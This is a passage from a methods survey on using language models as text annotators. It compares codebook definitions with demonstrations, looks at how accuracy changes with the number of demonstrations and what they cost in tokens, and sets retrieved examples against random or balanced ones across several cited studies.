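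Mishra and colleagues then added demonstrations, choosing for each text ones that resembled it. They swapped two labels throughout the demonstrations and changed nothing else. The swapped pairs were welfare and environmentalism for party platforms, protest and rally for the US reports, and assassination and terrorism for Pakistan. For the test sets, the next table gives the number of texts that a model had assigned to either label of the pair before the swap, and the share of those that moved to the other label afterwards.

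| Model and prompt | Party platforms | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, swapped demonstrations only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, original codebook added | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, swapped demonstrations only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original codebook added | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Without a codebook, both models followed the swapped labels for a large share of the texts, and the bigger model did so more often, consistent with Wei and colleagues' results. Adding the original codebook corrected many of these labels, especially for the bigger model on party platforms, where the share fell from 71% to 9%. It made little difference on the Pakistan reports, probably because the demonstrations there gave stronger evidence against the codebook. Each Pakistan prompt had 20 demonstrations, compared with 8 for platforms and 10 for US protests,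 and on average three-quarters of the 20 had the same label. The codebook prompt also lists the available labels, which the prompt with only demonstrations does not, so the difference between the rows is not purely an effect of the definitions.

The reverse experiment shows how much a changed codebook needs matching demonstrations. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of the same two labels and scored the models against the new mapping. The demonstrations kept their old labels in one condition and were relabeled to match the new definitions in the other, called the aligned condition.

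| Weighted F1 on the test sets | New definitions, old demonstration labels | New definitions, matching demonstration labels | Original definitions and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, party platforms | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Mistral-7B, US protests | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B, violence in Pakistan | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, party platforms | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |
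| Llama 3.3 70B, US protests | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence in Pakistan | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |

Relabelling the demonstrations recovered most of the loss in every row. When the researchers moved every definition to a different label, Mistral-7B scored about 0.02 with the old demonstration labels and between 0.49 and 0.70 with matching ones. If a project revises its codebook halfway through but keeps using demonstrations labelled under the old version, the model may keep applying much of the old rule, and a check against old gold labels would make the result look good.

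These results come from open-weight models with at most 70 billion weights and from three English-language political datasets. Larger models might weigh definitions and demonstrations differently. The demonstrations also had an unusually strong influence because they closely resembled the text being labelled. On two of the datasets, a simple vote among their labels reproduced most of the improvement from adding them. A definition might more easily override a handful of fixed demonstrations. Few real codebooks attach the definition of one category to the name of another, as this test did. The test shows whether a model follows a changed mapping between names and definitions, but not how well it learns a new boundary for a familiar category.

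Casanova and colleagues tested something closer to that second situation. They gave models definitions that were wrong for a dataset but still described some form of toxicity, such as a narrow definition of hate speech where the coders had used a broad one. Definitions that were too narrow lowered the share of messages the models flagged by 7 to 12 points, and the broadest ones raised it by 9 to 13. So a definition can widen or narrow a category even though, in Mishra and colleagues' audit, it could seldom override the meaning of a label's name. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so a researcher can't use it to detect a wrong definition.

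## How the number of demonstrations changes accuracy

The three codebooks in Çelebi and Penczynski's study held different numbers of examples, so their results could not show how much the number itself mattered. To measure this, a researcher can run a sweep, which means labeling the whole test set at several values of k and comparing the scores, while keeping the model, the instruction and the test texts the same.

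Brown and colleagues found that more demonstrations usually helped, and accuracy still often rises quickly and then levels off as demonstrations are added. In some studies, though, it rises and then falls. In a few, it falls from the first demonstration onwards, and in others it is still rising at the largest number tested. Results were also mixed in the first tests of chat models as annotators. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (2023) compared zero-shot with few-shot prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early LLaMA model. Demonstrations helped on some tasks but not others, and the results showed no conclusive pattern, even in relation to the number of categories.

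### Zero to eight demonstrations

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, a collection of short news items sorted into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Their instruction listed the four categories and asked for only the category name. They ran each model with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 demonstrations and turned off random sampling. The table gives macro F1.

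| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

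The two commercial models changed little. Llama 3.1 8B jumped by 0.34 with a single demonstration, held its level up to five, and at eight dropped almost back to where it began. Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score of the five and lost 0.27 of it at two demonstrations. (Its scores here are the ones that Dwivedi and Soni obtained after repairing the program that read its answers.)

Dwivedi and Soni conclude that models fall into four types. In their explanation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama can do the task but needs one example to learn the form of the answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama already has a good strategy, and one or two demonstrations lead it to reason about the examples instead of labelling the text. They recommend measuring each model's accuracy at several values of k before choosing one. This advice is sensible, but the four types are much less well supported because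 of the study's design.

One to three demonstrations cannot cover four topics. At k = 2, the prompt illustrates two topics and only names the other two in the instruction, so a model may favour the illustrated ones. Per-class scores at each k would show whether this happens, but the published scores are averages over all six shot counts. Missing topics can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B stayed near 0.78 at five and eight demonstrations, where every topic can appear.

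Dwivedi and Soni also used one fixed set of demonstrations for each value of k. They report 95% confidence intervals for Llama 3.3 70B of 0.864 to 0.945 at zero-shot and 0.574 to 0.694 at k = 2. They computed these by resampling the 200 articles, so the drop is very unlikely to be an accident of which articles were in the test, but two other demonstrations might not have caused the same drop. Llama 4 Scout's scores fall, recover, fall again and recover again, although the paper's abstract describes a steady decline. This pattern suggests that the particular demonstrations mattered a good deal. Dwivedi and Soni suspect this too, and they acknowledge that their scores are specific to one prompt.

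The test set of 200 articles was too small to confirm gains as small as those of the commercial models. Gemini gained 0.036 at its best k and GPT-4o mini gained 0.052, but neither gain was statistically significant. Dwivedi and Soni calculate that it would take at least 700 articles to detect a gain of 0.04 reliably. They also picked each model's best k on the same 200 articles they used to score it, which slightly inflates the score at that k.

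The strangest result in the table is the collapse in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at eight demonstrations. Something about those demonstrations or their arrangement, in which the articles appeared grouped by topic, is a more likely cause than the length of the prompt, which Dwivedi and Soni suggest overwhelmed the model. Eight AG News items, each a headline and a sentence or two, come to several hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model accepts 128,000.

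The jump at one demonstration is easier to believe, because other small models also fail without demonstrations and improve with a few. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested whether models can recognise light-verb constructions, phrases such as "take a walk" in which the verb adds little meaning. At zero-shot, models that failed typically answered no to everything. A prompt with one positive and one negative example for each of several verbs largely ended this, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 then reached 84% to 86% accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B instead accepted many phrases that it should have rejected. In cases like these, the first few demonstrations correct a misunderstanding of the task, which leaves much less for further ones to correct.

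### Past the peak

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, extended the range to 160 demonstrations and called the resulting decline over-prompting. They used sentences from software specifications. In the simpler task, a model decides whether a sentence states a functional requirement (something the software must do) or a non-functional one (such as a standard of speed or security). They tried three ways of picking demonstrations. The curves below come from the method that worked best for almost every model, which picked labelled sentences that shared distinctive words with the sentence being classified.

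On the larger of the two datasets, the accuracy of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B peaked at about 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, improved and then leveled off, while Mistral-7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start. On the other dataset, given more than 20 demonstrations, it either labeled every sentence functional or seemed to guess.

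The same split between small and large models appeared when Tang and colleagues used 12 classes. Both Llama models and Gemma declined steeply as demonstrations accumulated, and Llama 3.2 3B began to assign several classes to one sentence. The two GPT models lost little, and DeepSeek-V3 improved notably between 120 and 160 demonstrations. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 held steady while its macro F1 rose and then fell, so the extra demonstrations reduced its accuracy on the rare classes.

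Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to models' limited ability to use long inputs. That may be right for the smallest models but is doubtful for GPT-4o. The labelled sentences in the larger dataset average about 15 words, so 160 of them come to roughly 2,400 words, a small part of the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o accepts. Another possible explanation is the way demonstrations were picked. If each prompt contains the k most similar sentences, every increase in k adds sentences that resemble the query less than those already there, which may dilute the evidence from the closer matches. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

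Another result fits the Bayesian account, in which demonstrations are evidence about a rule. The 12-class labels followed an old edition of an international standard for software quality. When Tang and colleagues relabelled the data using the current edition, all seven models reached their best scores with fewer demonstrations. The new definitions were probably closer to what the models had learned in training, so the models needed less evidence to find the rule. But the relabelled task also had only nine classes, which may have reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

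The peak scores may be inflated because Tang and colleagues chose each model's best k on a single split of the data into examples and test sentences, then scored that k by cross-validation on the same dataset. Llama 3.1 8B did best with 10 to 20 demonstrations, reaching a weighted F1 of 0.95 on the functional/non-functional task, one point above the best fine-tuned model. A lead that small could come from having chosen k on the test data.

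### Where the curve flattens

Averaging scores over many random draws of demonstrations makes the result depend less on any single set. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) used ten random draws at each k from 0 to 128. Its texts were search results and tweets, mostly in Chinese, some of which advertised drugs, gambling, forged documents and the like. When classifying texts as illicit advertisements or not, Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved steadily up to 32 demonstrations and then levelled off. Two Phi-3 models improved less regularly, with much of their gain between 16 and 32. None of the models showed the collapse that Dwivedi and Soni found at eight demonstrations.

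Accuracy levels off with fewer demonstrations when they are retrieved. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the codebook and each text's nearest labelled neighbours. The table gives weighted F1 on their three test sets.

| Dataset | k = 0 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms, 49 categories | 0.404 | 0.549 | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.540 | 0.546 |
| US protests, 5 categories in the data | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.649 | 0.687 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
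| Violence in Pakistan, 12 categories | 0.548 | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.769 | 0.774 |

Three neighbours produced the whole gain on party platforms and 87% of the gain on the Pakistan reports. On the protest articles, going from 0 to 20 neighbours improved the score by 0.033, close to the margin of error of about 0.03 on each score. Mishra and colleagues chose the shot counts for their other experiments (8 for platforms, 10 for protests and 20 for Pakistan) on a separate development set. On the test set, 3, 8 and 15 would have scored about as well or slightly better. Once a curve is flat, the choice of k hardly matters, and the k that scores best on one sample of texts will often not score best on the next.

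Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in any of these sweeps. Their *ALTRA-TEST* is a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha among the three falls by more than a small tolerated margin. They applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and to 20 datasets, 12 of which contain text and the others images, audio or video.

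In tests on five of the datasets, the number of randomly chosen demonstrations ranged from 0 to 15. The test statistic changed little beyond three to five demonstrations, and only four verdicts changed after five. Two exceptions were a dataset of ironic messages, where the results were more sensitive to the number of demonstrations, and a dataset of ratings of synthetic speech, where two Gemini models were still improving at 15.

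The first five demonstrations did not help much on average. The models passed the test in 37.3% of the 201 pairings of model and dataset with zero-shot prompts, and in 35.3% with five demonstrations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from passing on 65% of its datasets to 80%, while the smaller of the two GPT-5.6 models fell from 41% to 29%.

A pass rate can hide improvement, however. In a dataset about loneliness, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90 with one another. Substituting a zero-shot label from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered this to 0.32, while substituting one made with five demonstrations lowered it only to 0.59. All eleven text models came closer to the humans when they had demonstrations, but none passed. On restaurant reviews, where every model passed without demonstrations, five examples moved most scores by a point or two. Apparently, the instruction was enough for the models to classify the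 reviews but did not convey the loneliness annotators' criteria.

### Demonstrations per category

Wu and colleagues also had the models sort the texts into 13 categories, twelve for different kinds of illicit advertisement and one for harmless texts. The sources, most of the models and the random selection were the same as in the yes-or-no task. This time no model's scores levelled off, and Llama's and Mistral's rose almost linearly up to the largest k.

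Accuracy leveled off at 32 demonstrations on the two-category task but had not leveled off at 128 on the 13-category task. These totals are close when counted per category, at 16 and about 10. The 13-category task had not yet reached the number of demonstrations per category at which accuracy leveled off on the two-category task.

Part of the reason is coverage. If a researcher draws k demonstrations at random from a pool in which C categories are equally common, the chance that a given category has no example in the prompt is

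$$P(\text{category missing}) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)^{k}$$

| Categories | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 73% | 28% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 49 | 92% | 72% | 52% | 7% |

With 13 categories and 16 random demonstrations, three or four categories will typically have no example. The model still sees their names in the instruction, but no example shows where the researcher sets their limits. A few random examples can do little for a long label set. When Mishra and colleagues had Mistral-7B classify text from party platforms into 49 categories, it scored 0.396 with eight random sentences as demonstrations and 0.404 with none.

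Scores kept rising beyond 64 random demonstrations, although 64 already include nearly all of the 13 categories, so coverage explains only part of the gain. The rest has to do with telling categories apart. Two categories form one pair, 13 form 78, and 49 form 1,176. Most pairs are never confused, but an example that helps separate gambling from fraud doesn't help separate hacking from data theft. The newspaper-letters task has only one distinction, between asking and merely complaining, and every well-chosen letter is relevant to it.

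*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 models with 1,000 to 128,000 tokens of demonstrations in the prompt. Classification scores rose steadily with more demonstrations, and long label sets are a likely reason. One of the five classification datasets, CLINC150, sorts short requests to a digital assistant into 150 categories. Each example takes about nine tokens, so 1,000 tokens hold about 110 examples, fewer than one per category, and 16,000 tokens hold about 1,800, or 12 per category.

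In a benchmark of five tasks, four of them classification, every model improved as prompts grew to 16,000 tokens, but the models diverged at greater lengths. The Mistral and Jamba models declined from 32,000 tokens, and the Llama 3.1 and some of the Phi-3 models declined after 64,000. Qwen2 barely declined, and GLM-4 kept improving. The largest losses occurred in two of the biggest models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models may well decline less at these lengths, but few annotation projects need thousands of demonstrations in a prompt.

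Zou and colleagues also tested why more examples help in classification. They removed from each prompt either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query or the 10% least similar. Removing the similar ones reduced accuracy far more, even when the researchers replaced them with dissimilar examples that had the same labels. A larger random set therefore helps partly because it is more likely to contain something close to the query.

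This explains how three retrieved neighbours could help so much on a task with 49 categories. Any one sentence from a party platform could plausibly belong to only a few of the categories, and retrieval supplies examples close to that sentence. The eight neighbours that Mishra and colleagues retrieved carried about four different labels on average, and the correct label was among them for 83.5% of test sentences. Mistral-7B scored 0.551 with eight neighbours and 0.513 with two examples from each of the 49 categories, 98 in all. The useful number to count is therefore examples per category when demonstrations are random or fixed, and examples from the few categories that plausibly fit the text when they are retrieved.

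No study here varied only the number of categories, so 10 to 16 examples per category is only a rough guide. With two classes, performance in Tang and colleagues' study peaked at 5 to 20 retrieved sentences, an average of 2.5 to 10 per class. Çelebi and Penczynski's promises codebook had 21 examples, an average of 10.5 per label, and GPT 5.4 may not have needed all of them.

### The same model in different studies

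Llama 3.1 8B appears in most of these studies. In the four compared below, its scores respond to added demonstrations in very different ways.

| Study | Task | Demonstrations | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and Soni | News, 4 topics | One fixed set at each k | 0.525 at k = 0, 0.865 at k = 1, 0.553 at k = 8 |
| Tang and colleagues | Software requirements, 2 classes | Similar to each text | Peak of 0.95 at 10 to 20, then a slow decline |
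| Wu and colleagues | Illicit advertisements, 2 classes | Random, ten draws | Rise to about 32, then level |
| Wu and colleagues | Illicit advertisements, 13 classes | Random, ten draws | Still rising at 128 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Violence in Pakistan, 12 classes | Nearest neighbours | 0.462 with label names only, 0.770 with 20 demonstrations |

The model's limited capacity probably doesn't explain the drop at eight demonstrations in the first row, because the other rows don't show it. When Mishra and colleagues gave the model ten whole news articles about protests, with a median length of 444 words, its score rose from 0.582 to 0.678. Mistral-7B's results also vary between studies. It was still improving at the largest number of demonstrations Tang and colleagues tested on their two-class task, but it levelled off at 32 on Wu and colleagues' two-class task and before 10 when Mishra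 and colleagues used neighbours as demonstrations.

The studies differ in their metrics, their prompts and possibly the exact version of the model, so any single row is weak evidence. Together, the rows are strong evidence against treating the shape of the curve as a fixed trait of a model, as Dwivedi and Soni's four types do. The task and the demonstrations affect the shape at least as much as the model does. A published curve for the same model on another task is therefore a poor basis for choosing k.

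Some of these declines are also more worrying than others. The large, sudden drops occur in the study that used a single set of demonstrations per k, while the study that averaged over ten draws found none. Tang and colleagues' gradual decline falls in between and is steep only for small models with many classes. With a large model and a few dozen short demonstrations, the extra ones more often leave accuracy unchanged.

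### What each demonstration costs

Doing nothing still costs money. Providers charge by the token, and every query repeats the whole prompt, so the number of input tokens for N texts is

$$\text{input tokens} \approx N \times (I + Q + k \times T)$$

where I is the length of the instruction and codebook, Q the length of the text to be labelled, and T the length of one demonstration with its label. Dwivedi and Soni give the same formula for a single prompt. Suppose a project has 10,000 newspaper letters, an instruction of 500 tokens, letters of 50 tokens, and demonstrations of 60.

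| Demonstrations | Tokens per prompt | Tokens for 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 5.5 million |
| 5 | 850 | 8.5 million |
| 20 | 1,750 | 17.5 million |
| 128 | 8,230 | 82.3 million |

Twenty demonstrations more than triple the input. The output is tiny if the model answers with one word. If it writes several hundred tokens of reasoning for each letter, the output may cost more than all the demonstrations, because providers usually charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads.

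At one dollar per million input tokens, using 20 demonstrations instead of none adds 12 dollars, a small amount for most projects. The added cost is larger when the demonstrations are long texts. A protest article of 444 words is about 600 tokens, so using ten such articles as demonstrations increases the input for 10,000 articles from 11 million tokens to 71 million. For Mistral-7B, those ten demonstrations raised weighted F1 on the protest test set by 0.019. The consistency measures require repeating the job with many prompts or over many runs, which multiplies the input cost for both short and long texts.

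Testing several values of k to find a good one takes comparatively few tokens, since it needs only a few hundred labelled texts. Running all six of Dwivedi and Soni's shot counts on 200 letters would take about 0.9 million tokens, a sixth of the total for one zero-shot pass over the 10,000 letters.

Prompt caching can remove most of the cost of fixed demonstrations. Many providers briefly store the intermediate results for the start of a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, they reuse those results and charge a reduced rate for those tokens. The letters prompt suits this well because the query comes last, so the first 1,700 tokens, which hold the instruction and demonstrations, stay the same and only the final 50 change.

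If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, and ignoring any storage charge, the 20-shot job costs as much as 2.2 million ordinary tokens instead of 17.5 million. Providers often set a minimum length for a reusable opening, commonly around a thousand tokens. A 500-token instruction would be too short to qualify, so the zero-shot job would cost its full 5.5 million tokens, more than the 20-shot job.

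Retrieved demonstrations lose most of this saving because they change with every letter. Even if the provider discounts the instruction, which stays the same, the 20-shot job costs as much as 13 million ordinary tokens. Shuffling fixed demonstrations for each query has the same effect, because the cache matches a prompt only up to the first change. Caching affects only price and speed. The model still uses the full prompt, so caching doesn't change how a large k affects accuracy.

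The time people spend labelling is often the larger expense. A fixed prompt with 20 demonstrations needs 20 labelled letters, plus those set aside for testing. A retrieval system needs a whole pool to search, and the pools in Mishra and colleagues' study held between 4,709 and 20,930 labelled texts. Wu and colleagues report that Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.943 with 200 demonstrations on the yes-or-no task, close to the 0.948 to 0.952 of the best models they fine-tuned on 4,480 labelled texts, and they describe this as using 22 times fewer labels. But they retrieved the 200 separately for each query, apparently from the same 4,480 texts, so somebody had to label the whole pool first.

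## Choosing which labelled texts to show

A researcher can use the same demonstrations for every text or have a program retrieve a new set for each. Retrieval usually gives more accurate labels, but mistakes in the example pool can affect the results in ways that are hard to spot.

### Codebook examples, random draws and balanced draws

The codebook is the easiest source of demonstrations, because it often includes worked examples. These are chosen to fit the definitions, but there may be only one or two per category, and examples chosen to make a definition clear may be ones the model would have labelled correctly anyway. A random sample of the labelled texts shows the model what real texts look like, but it often misses some categories when there are many.

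A balanced, or stratified, draw fixes the number of examples per category. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), a study of how models sort scientific citations by purpose, uses a fixed set of examples built this way. The researchers shuffled the list of labels once, then took one example for each label in turn until they reached the shot count. Three examples cover every category in their three-category dataset. In their six-category dataset, three examples would cover extension, motivation and uses, but not comparison, background or future work.

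Sun, Pendyala and colleagues (2026), in *When More Shots Don't Help*, compared random and balanced draws of examples, using tweets about the HPV vaccine. Three research assistants had labelled 1,050 tweets as in favour, against, or neutral or unclear, and the team kept the 756 on which all three agreed. They drew examples from half of these tweets and tested on the other half. Seven models labelled the test tweets with 0 to 30 examples, newly drawn for each tweet.

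Drawing equal numbers of examples from each stance often gave a higher macro F1, most clearly in the smaller models. The best score in the study, 0.90, came from GPT-4 Turbo with six examples, two per stance. GPT-4o mini got its own best score with no examples.

Much of the advantage of balanced examples probably came from the neutral or unclear category, which had only 62 of the 756 tweets. About 60% of random six-tweet draws would contain no tweets from this category. Macro F1 gives it a third of the weight, but the test half held only about 31 such tweets, so a few changed labels could shift the whole score. The study therefore could not measure the benefit precisely.

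### Retrieving the most similar texts

*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the six-step method that most later work builds on.

1. Embed the texts. An encoder, a model much smaller than the one that does the labelling, turns each pool text into a list of several hundred numbers called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The query goes through the same encoder.
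2. Compute the similarity between the query's embedding and every embedding in the pool.
3. Keep the k pool texts with the highest similarity.
4. Attach their labels, which have played no part in the search until now.
5. Put the examples in order, usually with the most similar first.
6. Build the prompt from the instruction, the examples and the query, and send it to the model.

The usual measure in step 2 is cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and a pool embedding v, it is

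$$\cos(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot v}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

Suppose the query is the letter about nurses on the late shift who have no bus home, and the search returns these scores (invented for illustration):

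| Letter in the pool | Label | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The last train now leaves before the evening shift ends. | no | 0.74 |
| The council must bring back the Sunday bus. | yes | 0.71 |
| Our street has had no bus since March. | no | 0.69 |
| The hospital should give its nurses free parking. | yes | 0.58 |

With k = 3, the prompt gets the first three. Two of them are complaints without a request, and their labels show that such letters count as "no". In the earlier Bayesian calculation, two such examples were enough to make "no" clearly the most likely label for this letter. Similarity search can find the examples relevant to a particular doubt with little computation, as long as the pool contains them.

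Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on film reviews, using three demonstrations from a different collection of reviews. Random examples gave an average accuracy of 87.95%, and the nearest ones gave 91.99%. Fine-tuning the encoder on sentiment labels raised accuracy to 93.43%, while fine-tuning it on unrelated tasks lowered accuracy to about 90%.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (*Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, 2024) and Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*Learn to Select*, 2025) tested random and retrieved examples on the same seven public datasets but used different 7-billion-weight models. Both also tested a word-overlap search, which needs no encoder and scores pool texts by the distinctive words they share with the query.

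| Average accuracy on seven datasets | Random | Word overlap | Nearest embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Peng and colleagues) | 71.2% | 75.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Jiang and colleagues) | 76.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Choosing examples by word overlap gives most of the gain over random selection, so a project without an encoder loses little by starting there. The gain varies widely between tasks. On the two datasets of positive and negative reviews, where random examples already gave more than 92% accuracy, retrieval added less than a percentage point in both studies. About half of the total gain in Jiang and colleagues' table comes from one dataset, SUBJ, where accuracy rose from 73.95% to 92.45%. The gain also varied in Wu and colleagues' tests on illicit advertisements, where both kinds of search beat random selection by more with 13 categories than with two. On the two-category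 task, the gap began to narrow at about 32 examples.

In an annotation project, the pool of labelled texts usually starts small and grows as people label more. *AnnoABSA* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling opinions in reviews, compared retrieval with random sampling in this setting. Retrieval gave higher F1 scores in every configuration.

### Nearest, random and balanced examples on political texts

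Mishra and colleagues compared the methods on larger label sets and with a full codebook in the prompt. The table gives weighted F1 on their test sets, using the shot counts (8, 10 and 20) they chose on the development set.

| Model and demonstrations | Party platforms | US protests | Violence in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.635 |
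| Mistral-7B, balanced random | 0.382 | 0.659 | 0.623 |
| Mistral-7B, nearest | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, random | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, balanced random | 0.481 | 0.646 | 0.703 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, nearest | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |

Random examples did not help on party platforms. On the Pakistan reports, they gave Mistral-7B about two-fifths of the gain that the nearest examples gave. On the protest articles, both models did worse with random examples than with none. Balancing the random examples across labels removed that loss but did not improve on using no examples. About 87% of those articles are labelled "protest or rally", so most examples drawn at random have that label, which may be why balancing helped there and not on the other two datasets.

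Mishra and colleagues also tested a compromise that retrieves the two nearest texts within each category. Every category then has examples, but many are unrelated to the query. For party platforms, this meant 98 sentences per prompt. Taking the 98 nearest sentences from the whole pool instead, regardless of label, raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.513 to 0.543 and Llama's from 0.527 to 0.582. On the Pakistan reports, with 24 examples, the same change raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.719 to 0.782 and Llama's from 0.767 to 0.808. The two methods did not differ reliably on the protest test set.

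Examples chosen from the whole pool may work better because they are more relevant, or because their labels are informative as a group. If six of eight neighbours carry the same label, that label is probably right, whereas two examples from every category provide no such clue. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison changes both relevance and the mix of labels at once.

### What the model adds to a vote among the neighbours

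If the neighbours' labels are enough to classify a text, a program could count them without using a language model. This is nearest-neighbour classification, a method from the 1960s. Mishra and colleagues used it to return the most common label among the retrieved texts, breaking ties by total similarity.

On party platforms, the vote scored 0.515 on the test set, against 0.551 for Mistral-7B with the same neighbours and the codebook. On the Pakistan reports, it scored 0.760 against 0.774. The vote recovered 74% to 75% of the gain that retrieval gave Mistral over the codebook alone on platforms, and 88% to 93% on the Pakistan reports, depending on whether the development or test set is used. Mishra and colleagues left out the protest articles because the gain there was too small for a stable ratio.

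Those percentages depend on the model. Llama 3.3 70B scores higher without examples, and the same calculation on its published test scores gives only about 35% for platforms and 55% for the Pakistan reports. A strong model therefore adds more than the headline range suggests, although Llama's lead over the vote was still only 0.056 for platforms and 0.046 for the Pakistan reports.

The lead comes from texts whose neighbours have different labels. The next table shows accuracy on the development sets. The "nearly tied" texts are the quarter with the smallest gap in total similarity between the two leading labels.

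| Neighbours' labels | Vote | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms, unanimous | 93.8% | 83.1% | 89.2% |
| Party platforms, nearly tied | 28.9% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| US protests, unanimous | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| US protests, nearly tied | 52.4% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan, unanimous | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Violence in Pakistan, nearly tied | 49.3% | 58.4% | 63.4% |

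When all the neighbours have the same label, the model can only repeat that label or give a different one, and on party platforms Mistral-7B wrongly gave a different one often enough to lose ten points. When the leading labels are nearly tied, picking the most common one is close to guessing, and the model can use the wording of the text and the definitions to choose between them. It still mislabels many of these texts. For example, one sentence in the platforms data reads "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." Its eight neighbours had six different labels, and the correct one, market regulation, appeared once, in fourth place. Mistral-7B answered economic growth, the label of the nearest neighbour.

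Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, found the same division on other data. They gave four open-weight models the eight nearest rows from each of 19 tables of numbers and categories, and compared them with a vote that gave closer rows more weight. The vote averaged 85.50% and the best model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 85.26%. When the neighbours were split four to four, three of the four models beat the vote, Gemma 3 27B by 3.6 points. When five to seven of the eight neighbours had the same label, the vote beat all four models. Table rows probably give a language model less useful information than sentences do, so the comparison may understate the benefit of using a model on text.

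### What rare categories lose

A neighbour can help only if the correct category has texts close to the query, and rare categories have few texts. In the development set of party platforms, the correct label was among the retrieved examples for 84.1% of all sentences but only 66% of those in the rarest third of categories. The extreme case is the "demonstration" category in the protest data, meaning a public gathering, whose label appeared among the ten retrieved examples for only 12% of its articles.

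This barely changes weighted F1. When Mishra and colleagues added retrieved examples to Llama 3.3 70B's codebook prompt, weighted F1 on the protest test set fell from 0.652 to 0.639, while macro F1 fell from 0.480 to 0.411. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 rose and its macro F1 fell slightly. A project that chooses its method by weighted F1 could therefore adopt retrieval and miss the rare events it set out to find.

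According to *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026), all the retrieved examples may share one class when the data are unbalanced, and the model may then repeat that class regardless of the text. The paper describes a quota as a remedy, such as showing the four nearest yes letters and the four nearest no letters. A quota has little downside with two categories, but with 49 it leads to the two-per-category prompts that did worse than plain retrieval on party platforms.

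### Choosing examples by what they teach

Similarity can be a poor guide to which examples will be useful. In *Delta-KNN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had models judge from transcripts whether a speaker had Alzheimer's disease. All the speakers had described the same picture, so their transcripts were similar in content. The signs of the disease lie in vocabulary and sentence structure, which an encoder trained to match meanings may largely ignore. With four examples, two from each class, Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.7% on one test set when the examples were random and 70.1% when they were the most similar ones. On a second group of 130 people, it reached 73.1% and 71.0% respectively.

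Delta-KNN replaces similarity with a measured gain. For every pair of labelled texts i and j, the researchers asked the model for the probability of j's correct label, first without a demonstration and then with i as the only one. The gain is the difference:

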